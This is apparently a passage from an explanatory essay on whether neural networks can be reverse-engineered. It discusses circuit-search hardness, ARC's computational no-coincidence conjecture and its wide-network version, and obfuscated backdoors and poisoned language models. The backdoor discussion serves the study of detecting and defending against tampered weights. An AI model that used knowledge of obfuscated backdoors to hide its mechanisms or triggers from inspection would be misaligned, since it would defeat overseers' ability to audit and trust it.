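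Adolfi and colleagues argue that the search method ACDC is well suited to this easier problem but unlikely to solve the harder one. This would fit Makou and colleagues' finding that ACDC seems to pick one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

These are worst-case results, and like Rice's theorem they rule out only a method that always works. SAT solvers often handle large NP-complete problems, though one got stuck on the Jane Street puzzle, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to use them for some of the searches. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easy, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. However, a decompiler doesn't need the smallest circuit, because people can read a program with a few redundant lines.

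### Whether surprising behaviour must have an explanation

Whether there is anything to find is a separate question from how hard the search is in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors, hopes there always is. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, there ought to be some explanation.

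The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits and never give two inputs the same output. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit can easily have a reason for producing none. For example, if it flips every bit, an input ending in ten zeros always gives an output ending in ten ones.

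According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice does. The advice serves as an explanation, and the remaining 1 per cent allows for arguments that are convincing but are not proofs. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

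The organisation cares about the conjecture because a trained network is also a kind of coincidence. Its error is far lower than a random network's, and the researchers want to explain why from its internal structure. They say that if the conjecture were false, they might lose faith that networks can be explained this way.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step towards a version for neural networks. The calculation about coincidences needs random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and many random networks don't behave that way. With suitably scaled weights, if the values feeding into a layer have correlation *k* for two inputs, the next layer's have correlation

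`C(k) = E[σ(z₁)·σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]`

where σ is the activation function, E means the average, and *z₁* and *z₂* are normally distributed with correlation *k*. For ReLU, *C*(0) is 1/π, or about 0.32. Two unrelated inputs already look somewhat alike after one such step, and after many layers the network can hardly tell them apart. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that in very wide networks the correlation dies away exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. Tanh qualifies, and so does ReLU with about 0.40 subtracted. For such networks, they propose as the coincidence that no input in some set ever makes all the outputs negative.

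They don't take a side on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and they think we should expect some inside AI models. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so sceptics can also challenge it by looking for counterexamples to those versions.

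The conjecture would be of limited use to a decompiler, because it would guarantee that advice exists but not that anyone can find it. The Alignment Research Center also doesn't require that people can understand the explanation, as long as a program can use it.

Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture either. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property for a simple reason. The advice could consist of the original circuit, that reason and the random numbers the obfuscator used. The checker would rerun the obfuscator on the original circuit with the same random numbers and confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit. So an unreadable program can have a short explanation, as long as the explanation includes how the program was made.

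### What ordinary training is likely to produce

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for hiding how it works, and Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated backdoors are unlikely to arise from it. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, and Lee and colleagues' ranking programs arguably fit that description. But training has produced induction heads and clock-face addition, which people can read even though the networks weren't rewarded for being readable. Real tampering can leave traces too, since Astra identified some poisoned language models from their weights alone.

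The theorems therefore matter most to someone who receives weights from a person they don't trust. Even then, one bad example doesn't make reverse-engineering pointless. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart, and concedes that a single pathological example might interest only theorists. Such an example would leave open how often methods fail and whether they can fail gracefully.

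In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center takes the worst case more seriously, arguing that standard analysis of a model's mechanisms would be hopeless if someone could adversarially obfuscate its weights. The post proposes getting around this by watching training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that in their own game, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger.

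The post's example of an explanation that relies on history is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. This description is very short, but turning it into the network takes an enormous amount of computing, so the author suggests adding longer programs that run faster. This part of the plan is still vague. The author admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

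Watching training also requires being present when it happens, and the bank wasn't. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes much more work than the training itself. The customer must also know which procedure to ask for, and a bank that hires experts to design its model usually doesn't.
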